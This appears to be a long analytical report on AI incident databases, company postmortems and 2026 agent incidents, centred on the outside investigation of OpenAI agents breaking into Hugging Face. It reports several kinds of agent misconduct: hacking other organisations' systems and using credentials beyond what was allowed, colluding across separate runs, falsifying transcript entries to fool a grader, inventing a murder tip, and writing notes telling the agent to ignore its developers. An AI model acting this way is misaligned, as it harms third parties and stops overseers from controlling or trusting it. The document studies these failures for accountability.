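| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | nearly halved |

Total harm rose, but harm per conversation fell, so the label is "mitigating". When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, "mitigating" had a 59% probability, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%.

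Annual totals also hide a large change within 2025. With the same inputs, there were about 51,000 such conversations a week in January 2024, and 60% of them, or about 31,000, got a bad response. In December 2025 there were about 365,000 a week, and 8% of them, or 29,000, got a bad response. By this estimate, the weekly number of bad responses rose until the summer of 2025 and then fell back to roughly where it had started, although seven times as many people were having these conversations. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses changes like this.

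The calculation depends on results from OpenAI, which chose the tests and graded its own models. The tests used difficult conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The figure for early 2024 is a guess, because OpenAI published nothing on its older models. Other companies' chatbots may have improved less, or been better to begin with.

The incident databases contributed very little. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a few of which described large numbers of users rather than single cases. Even on the highest reading, the 2025 entries represent about 110,000 conversations, under 3% of the estimate.

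The method also reached no conclusion on two of its other examples, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because nobody knows how many attacks criminals attempt. This is in tension with the confident conclusion about deepfakes from Abraham and colleagues, though the papers don't directly contradict each other because scams are only one use of deepfakes. Still, drawing no conclusion seems better when the only measure of exposure is GitHub bookmarks.

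### Missing incidents, details and money

Before an event reaches a database, someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell a reporter or regulator, and an editor must then find the story and accept it. If half of the remaining cases were lost at each of these six stages, under 2% would reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues expect the recorded events to be dramatic ones with English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard. A credit-scoring program that quietly penalises poor districts where people speak another language would probably never appear.

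The maintainers also warn in their guide that the database is not a complete census and that nobody should present its counts as safety rates without a measure of use. McGregor is less careful in his June post, where he calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms". To counter the bias towards English-language news, Atherton searches local media himself, as he did for Kosovo. The AI Incident Database (2026) had earlier added Croatian cases from 2023 and 2024 in a similar way. These searches make the archive more complete, but each one adds a cluster of cases that looks like a trend.

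It also creates a delay between a report and its entry in the database, which the correction by Abraham and colleagues seems to miss. They measured the time from an event to a report about it, which averaged 170 days for self-driving cars. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page also charts the time to the first report. But a Kosovo video from August 2025 entered the database only in the summer of 2026, and even if local reporters had covered it at once, neither measure would include the months before it was entered. Correcting for this delay would require old copies of the database.

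The entries also contain little technical detail, because news stories seldom give the model's version, its instructions or the safeguards in place, and the editors rightly refuse to guess. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, accept that some uncertainty about causes and systems is unavoidable and suggest ways for editors to record it. Recording the uncertainty is honest, but engineers usually need the missing details to prevent a similar incident.

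The companies have those details, and McGregor had hoped they would share them. Eight years later, he writes that they have not, and he blames the law. A written account of harm can be used as evidence in court. In March 2026 a jury held Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. He advises companies to collect incidents privately and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This might make products safer, but outsiders would have as little information as before.

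McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because governments already collect data on software vulnerabilities and companies object less. Such a scheme would have covered few of the 148 entries from May to July, most of which involve problems such as scams, fake images and invented legal citations. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports that he also appeals to companies' own interests, arguing that without good government statistics, the public will blame responsible companies for the harm done by the worst one.

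Money is also a problem. The database relies on donations, grants and engineers from the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. In January 2026, McGregor began a series of posts about its financial needs with *Funding the AIID* (2026). The database has lasted much longer than the COVID Tracking Project, with far fewer people. But if Atherton left, the number of new incidents recorded would probably fall sharply, and someone looking only at the chart might think that AI had become safer.

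### What the databases are good for

These problems matter little to someone who only wants to know whether a kind of failure can happen, because one well-documented case is enough to show that it can. In May 2026 the database recorded hidden instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court, apparently meant to manipulate an AI system that would read it. Other courts can take precautions without knowing how common such instructions are. People planning to use AI for a new purpose can also look up what went wrong for others. The AI Incident Database's *Blog* lists an August 2026 case study on doing this.

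The databases can also help people find out who acted after an incident. The AI Incident Database attaches later fines, recalls and apologies to the original event. For example, the Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended a robotaxi service after one of its cars hit two pedestrians, and Zoox issued a recall after one of its vehicles drove into a smoke-filled fire scene. Abraham and colleagues point out that self-driving cars have identifiable owners whom a regulator can order to stop, whereas anyone can copy and run deepfake software. These records are incomplete too, so when an entry lists no response, the editors may just not have found one.

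## Failure reports written by AI companies

AI companies have technical details about their failures that the incident databases lack. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published several accounts of their own failures, some with details that no outsider could have worked out. But the companies have a stake in how their failures look, and outsiders can check only parts of what they publish.

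### The flattering update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model began to flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company's monitoring and users' feedback had made the problem clear, so engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

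In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised better training and more guardrails. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He was much happier with the second account, dated 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

The second account explains how the flattery probably arose. During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers on several measures, called reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring answers. The April update added a signal based on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

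An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total and user ratings the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal's share drops to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

The model did well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a small trial with users, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI could easily have left this out of its report, and including it makes the report more credible.

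The explanation of the cause is harder to judge. OpenAI published no scores, weights or test results with it, and described it as an "early assessment". Finding out how much the thumbs-up ratings mattered would require training the model again without them, which only OpenAI could do.

### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the company's servers and software that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

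The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. On 25 August, a wrong setting caused a second fault, which made some models insert stray text, such as Thai characters in the answer to an English question.

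The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip. It sometimes dropped the most likely next word from Claude's options. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, and the workaround happened to hide this fault. They removed it in late August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also produced different symptoms on different systems, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic's privacy rules, though sensible, kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong.

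Anthropic reported that the first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests and, over the whole period, about 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool. These figures can both be right, because if each message has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sends 45 messages has about a 30% chance of at least one error. A company that wanted to play down the fault could have published only the 0.8% figure.

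Anthropic posted short updates on a public page, *Model output quality* (2025), while engineers were still working. According to the page, the full account followed on 17 September. The account includes code that reproduces the compiler's behaviour, and Anthropic sent an example to the engineers who had developed the faulty part, so people outside the company could confirm at least that behaviour. Outsiders can't check the percentages or the company's statement that it never lowers quality to cope with heavy demand.

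### OpenAI's six incidents and its deadlines

In 2026 AI companies had to explain what their agents had done to other people's systems. After the press reported more misbehaviour by its agents on the public internet, OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. OpenAI published its rules on 16 September, together with reports on six incidents.

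*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises the incidents. An unreleased model wrote notes for itself to use later that included directions to ignore its developers. Another model, during training, tried to hide mistakes and invent missing data. A third looked for login credentials it had no permission to use, and made up a company's earnings when it couldn't get the real figures. In the remaining cases, models put files on public websites without permission or passed messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate.

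OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed all the incidents in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. Both can be true only if OpenAI took more than four months to notice that incident.

OpenAI gave two causes: its security controls were too weak, and its models had improved faster than it expected. Many security experts emphasised the first, telling reporters that basic controls could have prevented many such incidents. Outsiders have little evidence for judging this, because much of the behaviour took place inside OpenAI's training systems. The company counted 27 notes with improper directions, but that number means little without the number of notes it searched.

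Under the new rules, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Deadline for a public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | longer, with no fixed number of days announced |

OpenAI expects to use the slowest track mostly for complex cases that involve other organisations. People outside the company may need to act in those cases, so the firm deadlines mostly cover the less urgent ones. The company may publish an early notice before it finishes investigating, but it can delay the details for legal or security reasons. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if a reviewer overrules them, but they cannot appeal to anyone outside the company.

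These promises are voluntary, and OpenAI can change them. They are still useful because journalists and employees now have dates to hold the company to.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's six reports left out a more serious event, in which one of its agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website*, a Reuters story published by KSL, calls it the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website.

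*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed an inbox for the general public. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its own investigation.

The apology came in September. Since OpenAI had waited a month before telling the government, it must have known about the breach by the end of August, at least two weeks before it published the six incidents. Readers of the six reports could not have known that OpenAI was withholding a worse incident, though the company may have had good reasons not to publish details of a weakness in a government website.

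OpenAI could have warned the people who ran the portal before it knew why its agent had broken in. A short message with the date, the affected system and what the agent seemed to have reached would have let them look for damage in their own records. OpenAI could have corrected any mistakes later, as Anthropic did with its short updates in 2025.

### Real forms on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on its own agents. The report sorts the cases into four groups: running commands on someone else's server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data without the required pass or payment, and getting round limits on the model's own web tool. Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

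In one case, Claude was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) recounts that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), it filed one in May and 19 in August. If someone had caught the first one in time, Anthropic could have prevented the rest.

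The police tip came from another test, in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made up tasks for itself on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page had a form for submitting information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form, posing as a witness who recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

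Anthropic said it had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms in general. This explanation is probably accurate, and a rule against forms would have stopped this tip. But the model would have been just as willing to invent a witness, which is more worrying.

Descriptions of the same events varied a lot. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes *The New York Times*'s description of the agents as "acting on their own" when they tried to get into government websites. Without context, that phrase makes the police tip sound more spontaneous than it was, since Anthropic had sent the model to random websites to find things to do. Anthropic's summary, by contrast, understates the seriousness of a fabricated murder tip by listing it under sensitive forms. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told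 Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) takes its headline from the instruction that the model had arguably broken.

The police had their own record of the tip, so outsiders could check it better than most of the report. Anthropic gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have, and it did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Readers therefore can't ask the other organisations whether they agree that the impact was minimal.

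### Three intervals

Hoefer points out that the police tip involves several clocks, and they ran at very different speeds:

- From the event to its detection took 72 days. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September.
- From detection to telling the police took 9 days, until 7 October.
- From then to publication took 2 days, until 9 October.

The police said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip was unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days, and detection took almost nine tenths of that time. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those weeks using a nonexistent witness's account to look for a suspect.

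A notification deadline could have saved at most the nine days. OpenAI's deadlines would not have shortened the longest interval either, because they can't start until someone notices a problem. Anthropic published nine business days after finding the tip, too late for OpenAI's fastest track but in time for its second.

Another Anthropic case took even longer to detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a test in January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system. The company found it in August. Compared with the two failures from 2025, the difference is large:

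| Failure | Began | Company recognised it | Full account | Time to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering ChatGPT update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 2 May | 3 days |
| Worse answers from Claude | 5 August 2025 | late August | 17 September | about 3 weeks |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 9 October | about 10 weeks |
| Unauthorised access during a test | January 2026 | August | 9 September | about 7 months |

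Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but there is a likely explanation. The first two failures affected products used by millions of people, many of whom complained. The other two involved no customers, and the victims apparently didn't notice, so Anthropic learned of these failures only by searching its logs.

### What only the company can find

The strongest argument for self-reporting is that some incidents would otherwise stay unknown. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic had reached had not detected the activity. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records but learned of it from Anthropic.

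Searching the logs is difficult even for the company. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The review examined 141,006 test runs but missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering records for METR, the outside group that had also investigated OpenAI, and that led them to the January case. The prospect of an outside review therefore improved the company's own search before the outside review took place.

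Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. But a method that misses 40% of incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time. Using Claude as the reviewer may also be a weakness. The same report concluded that Claude had tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet during these incidents, and the reviewer had to recognise much the same evidence.

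The police tip turned up 19 days after Anthropic published that result. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because Anthropic considers it much less severe than the unauthorised access, but Anthropic is using its own severity scale.

### What the company chooses to tell

A company that reports on itself decides what counts as an incident, when to mention it and which cause to emphasise. Several of the 2026 disclosures came only after outside pressure. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. According to Fischer and Presta, it did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

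The cause a company reports determines what people will try to fix. In July Anthropic explained that Claude had been able to reach the internet because of how the test environment was set up, although Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access. In September Anthropic added that the model itself had also been at fault, because it had misread the evidence about where it was and pursued its task recklessly. Someone who read only the first explanation might have thought that correcting a setting would solve the problem. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the second, less comfortable explanation, but nobody could have forced it to do so.

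Companies can also leave questions unanswered. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic again whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic during the tests before 23 July, and whether anyone had been responsible for checking the network logs. Anthropic's first reply had not addressed this. The answer would show whether the company had no warning or missed one.

The fear of lawsuits that McGregor blames for companies' silence also discourages candid reports. Companies have a reason not to search for incidents too, since one that examines hundreds of millions of transcripts will find embarrassing things, while one that examines none can truthfully say it knows of no incidents. So, as with vaccine reports, the number of incidents each company discloses is a bad way to compare their safety.

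Anthropic and OpenAI have both let METR examine some of their records. Anthropic's agreement, announced in September 2026, was for an initial eight weeks, and the company said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed.

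## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

METR first saw OpenAI's records at the end of July 2026, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could break into software. Without any person telling them to, roughly 700 agents running on those models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which were not part of the test, and obtained credentials, private code and a small amount of customer data.

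Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside investigators have each published a long account of the incident. Hugging Face worked mainly from its own logs and some that the agents left behind. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and its own security records, and the investigators worked from the material OpenAI gave them.

### From the attack to the reports

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and the company shuts them out |
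| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents did it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to agents misbehaving in its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 27 or 28 July | Hugging Face publishes its forensic account |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms with the outside investigators |
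| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous AI agent system. It said the company did not know which model the system used and was still checking whether customers' data was affected. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls this the right level of certainty for a first notice.

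The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. OpenAI explains in its technical report that this match and an online account found in both investigations connected the two cases.

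When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on 21 July, it said its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true but incomplete, because the alert came six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack, and it concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI acknowledged in its August report that it had also missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to agents doing similar things in the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders repaired the service, but the people leading the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

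Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but, as Fortune (2026) noted, gave no date for it. The report appeared 36 days after the first disclosure.

### The terms of the inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the inquiry with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another group that studies risks from AI. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, in three visits of two days each. OpenAI agreed with them on seven questions:

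1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble those in an earlier METR post on how outsiders should investigate such an incident, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Agreeing on questions beforehand is probably the closest an accident inquiry can get to a drug trial's protocol, because it stops investigators from reporting only the most striking findings.

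But it also let OpenAI exclude questions from the inquiry. It did not cover three topics from METR's earlier post: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The inquiry also left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and how well the company had investigated and responded.

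OpenAI paid the investigators no fee, but it gave them free use of its models to analyse the data. They estimate that this use was worth about $400,000. It is less worrying than a payment of that size would be, because it went towards the inquiry.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they asked for data and OpenAI's staff fetched it. They also spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

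OpenAI let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but could remove any other non-public information from the published report. In response, the investigators opened the report with a statement from METR that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, who had at least seen what OpenAI removed.

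OpenAI withheld some material that would have been useful, including some details of how it had trained the main model and some figures on the size of the tests. It also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators' private report had more than a hundred, and they had to paraphrase some of the rest.

The published report therefore doesn't give the exact number of agents that OpenAI launched, only that it was "tens of thousands" or more. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages without permission, which is 6% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 1.3% if it launched 90,000. This percentage is a rough guide to how often agents in these tests joined the group. Agents already in the group readily followed the others into the attack. Of the 533 that had been in contact with others for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

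### How the findings changed

OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days. It invited them back twice, and they learned much more each time:

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | about 80, then 200 more | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | What the agents wrote about and how they reasoned, but not how well organised they were |
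| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | Who wrote what and in what order, and that some agents had falsified records |

OpenAI also provided a copy of the agents' messages, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, but agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of entries each. Once reassembled, the entries came to over 70,000 messages and files, so counting each entry as a message would have overstated the traffic by a factor of about seventeen.

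The first 285 transcripts were a poor sample because OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the break-in, much as *Anaesthesia* at first asked for spreadsheets mainly from trials that looked odd. During the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Using the transcripts, they could identify who had written only three of those 15. With so few messages, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%, but the sample showed that many of the attackers were probably missing from the transcripts.

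OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them. It estimated the true share at roughly 30%, since some searches would have failed even when the author was in the data. Repeating the test counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company was confirming that its own data was inadequate. On 3 August the investigators had proposed a fuller dataset, but said they could go ahead without it if they described the gaps. OpenAI at first chose the faster option of going ahead without it.

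For the third visit, OpenAI looked for every run of the test by the two models between 7 and 13 July in which the agent had used the main place where agents left messages. The search produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

The fuller data corrected some basic misunderstandings. "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, was an agent's name, not a stage of some large project as the investigators had thought. It usually referred to an agent that had been handing out work to hundreds of others. The investigators had also been unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent, but now that they could trace nearly any message to its author, they found that each name usually did.

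The explanation of the agents' motive changed too. On 21 July OpenAI said that all the evidence suggested the models were fixated on finding solutions to the test. Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion a week later but presented it as an inference. The outside investigators found that the agents had worked out how to get the correct answers before they attacked Hugging Face. Many of the agents believed that an automated grader would also check how they got them, so they went looking for information about the grader. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check.

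This correction is less certain than it sounds. An AI model reviewed the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It classified 97 as seeking access to the grader or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' work. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

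### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators repeated their completeness test on the larger dataset. They randomly selected 100 messages sent between 7 and 13 July, excluding files, and had AI agents search every transcript for the point where each message was written.

The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent that had probably or certainly written the message, or a script that sent it, but not the action itself. In some of these cases the transcript ended too early, and in others a restart had wiped part of it. One message could not be matched to any agent. (The breakdown lists seven messages in the middle group, which makes 101 in total, so the investigators probably counted one twice.)

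Suppose the search had traced all 100 randomly chosen messages. If 3% of all the messages came from agents missing from the dataset, each chosen message would have a 97% chance of being traceable, and the chance of tracing all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. Tracing all 100 would therefore have shown, with 95% confidence, that missing agents sent less than about 3% of the messages.

With one of the 100 sampled messages untraced, the upper limit on the untraced share rises to about 4.7%. METR concludes that the agents in the dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity. The best estimate is 99%, but a sample of 100 is only enough to show that the share is above about 95%. A sample of 1,000 with ten untraced messages would have lowered the limit to about 1.7%.

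An agent's transcript may be incomplete. The 93 exact matches suggest that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity, with a plausible range of 86% to 97%. A separate estimate put the loss from restarts alone at 3% to 4%.

The test could also miss some agents because it started from one main collection of messages, and agents sometimes communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this collection held at least 95% of the messages on the service where it was kept, but the investigators did not check that figure carefully. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main collection would probably be missing from both the messages and the transcripts.

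OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, a week after the attack. By then agents had gained enough access to OpenAI's systems that they could probably have deleted some messages, and a random sample of the surviving messages can't reveal deleted ones. The investigators therefore searched the transcripts, where an agent's attempt to delete messages should still be visible, and found attempts but none that succeeded. However, they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy, when deletion would have been easiest.

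The investigators also had to reconstruct when events happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They searched for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, and estimated the other times from those. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 of the known times and estimated them from the remaining ones. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test was easier than the real task because known times tend to come in clusters, so a hidden time was likely to have a known one nearby.

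### Falsified entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that agents deliberately falsified to show a command or result that was not real, so an outside investigator cannot make the usual assumption that the raw data records what happened. METR reports that, in the cases it saw, agents explored this to deceive the grader they imagined, not people. But the false entries could also mislead an investigator who reads the same transcripts.

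All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, including one whose fake result was the word "SPOOFTEST". The count of 96 is a minimum, because the AI search missed at least one agent whose falsified entry the investigators already knew about.

A very good forgery might not be visible in the transcript, just as someone who invents patients with a decent random-number program leaves no repeated rows. The investigators answer that there is a large gap between crude tests and a perfect forgery, and that they would have expected some half-successful attempts in between but found none. This argument is sensible, though it depends on the same AI search noticing such attempts.

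The transcripts also contain the agents' written reasoning, and a separate search found no sign that agents had manipulated it. Someone who doubts an entry can therefore check the reasoning for signs that the agent planned to fake it. Comparing the OpenAI transcripts with Hugging Face's server logs for a random sample of actions would be a stronger check and a good test of both records, because falsifying a command in a transcript would not change what the servers had logged.

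### The AI analyst

Most of the transcripts were extremely long. If they averaged 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work, to read them all. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack and ran about 5% of the agents. The other 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since made inaccessible, even to its own researchers. The investigators could read what that model had done, but could not run it again to see, for example, whether it would have behaved better on a test it could pass honestly.

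The AI analysts made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators searched for agents that had thought about alerting a human, the AI flagged ten cases, of which only three to six were real. (None of those agents went on to alert anyone.)

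The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the case, said the first might have made it sound too serious.

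The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have, so they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Such deception is less likely to have distorted the number of agents in the attack than the account of their motives, because anyone with the transcripts can recheck whether an agent took part. Judgements about what an agent wanted, or how sophisticated its plans were, depend much more on the reader.

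A model from another developer would have helped as a second reader, because it would be less likely to have the same biases. OpenAI might object to sending its transcripts to a competitor, but an open-weight model, which anyone can download, could run on OpenAI's own machines. Hugging Face had already used one, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, because safety filters on the commercial models it tried first had blocked the attack logs. The METR team ran into similar filters until OpenAI turned them off.

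Even with AI help, the investigators did not have time to read everything. Their analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators mostly did not get round to using the results from three of their twelve searches of the full dataset, including one on how agents evaded security checks.

### Three accounts of the same attack

Hugging Face published its forensic account four weeks before the other two reports. Willison (2026) called it "extremely detailed" in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the account's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had been using and matched them with its own logs.

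These records were good evidence of what the attackers did and which data they reached, but weaker evidence of who they were and why they did it. The summary refers throughout to "the agent", but the outside investigators later counted about 700 agents. Hugging Face would then have recovered only 25 actions per agent, so either most of the agents did very little or it recovered only part of what they did.

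OpenAI's technical report covers the longest period, from May to late July. It is the main source on the missed warnings and on a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July. Both were outside the scope of the METR inquiry. The METR team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. CrowdStrike, a security company hired by OpenAI, validated some of the report's findings.

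Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's 37-page report notably less technical than Hugging Face's account. It included no code and left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. The 91-page METR report describes those instructions in part, saying they made clear that agents should use only one specified weakness in the target software. OpenAI also quoted several of the agents' messages in a shorter article it published the same day.

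In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thought OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and lacked reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. The METR report astonished him. His complaint about OpenAI is partly fair. The company admitted that it should have responded earlier, but it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents and did not explain why staff let the June test continue.

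In that shorter article, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. But for its investigation, the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. If the current system includes those improvements, the test was much too easy, like MIT's test of its instructions on the ten incidents it had used to write them. OpenAI also gave no false-alarm rate, and staff may ignore a monitor that raises the alarm every day.

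The accounts also differ on some details. METR says an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI says it found 14. METR puts the first successful command on Hugging Face's servers at around 16:00 on 11 July, but an agent's reasoning quoted by OpenAI puts it at 17:24. The agent may have found two credentials first and the rest later, and the two times may refer to different attempts. These differences don't change the overall story, but they show that three detailed reports can leave simple facts unsettled when no one has the job of reconciling them.

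### Who set the terms

Casar called the investigators "hand-picked", which is accurate in that OpenAI chose whom to let in. OpenAI also set the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data, commented on drafts and could remove whatever it wanted. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from the last seven days. This left out the weeks in which staff missed the early signs and the days in which agents took control of part of OpenAI's own network. These periods are arguably the most important for judging whether the company can control its models.

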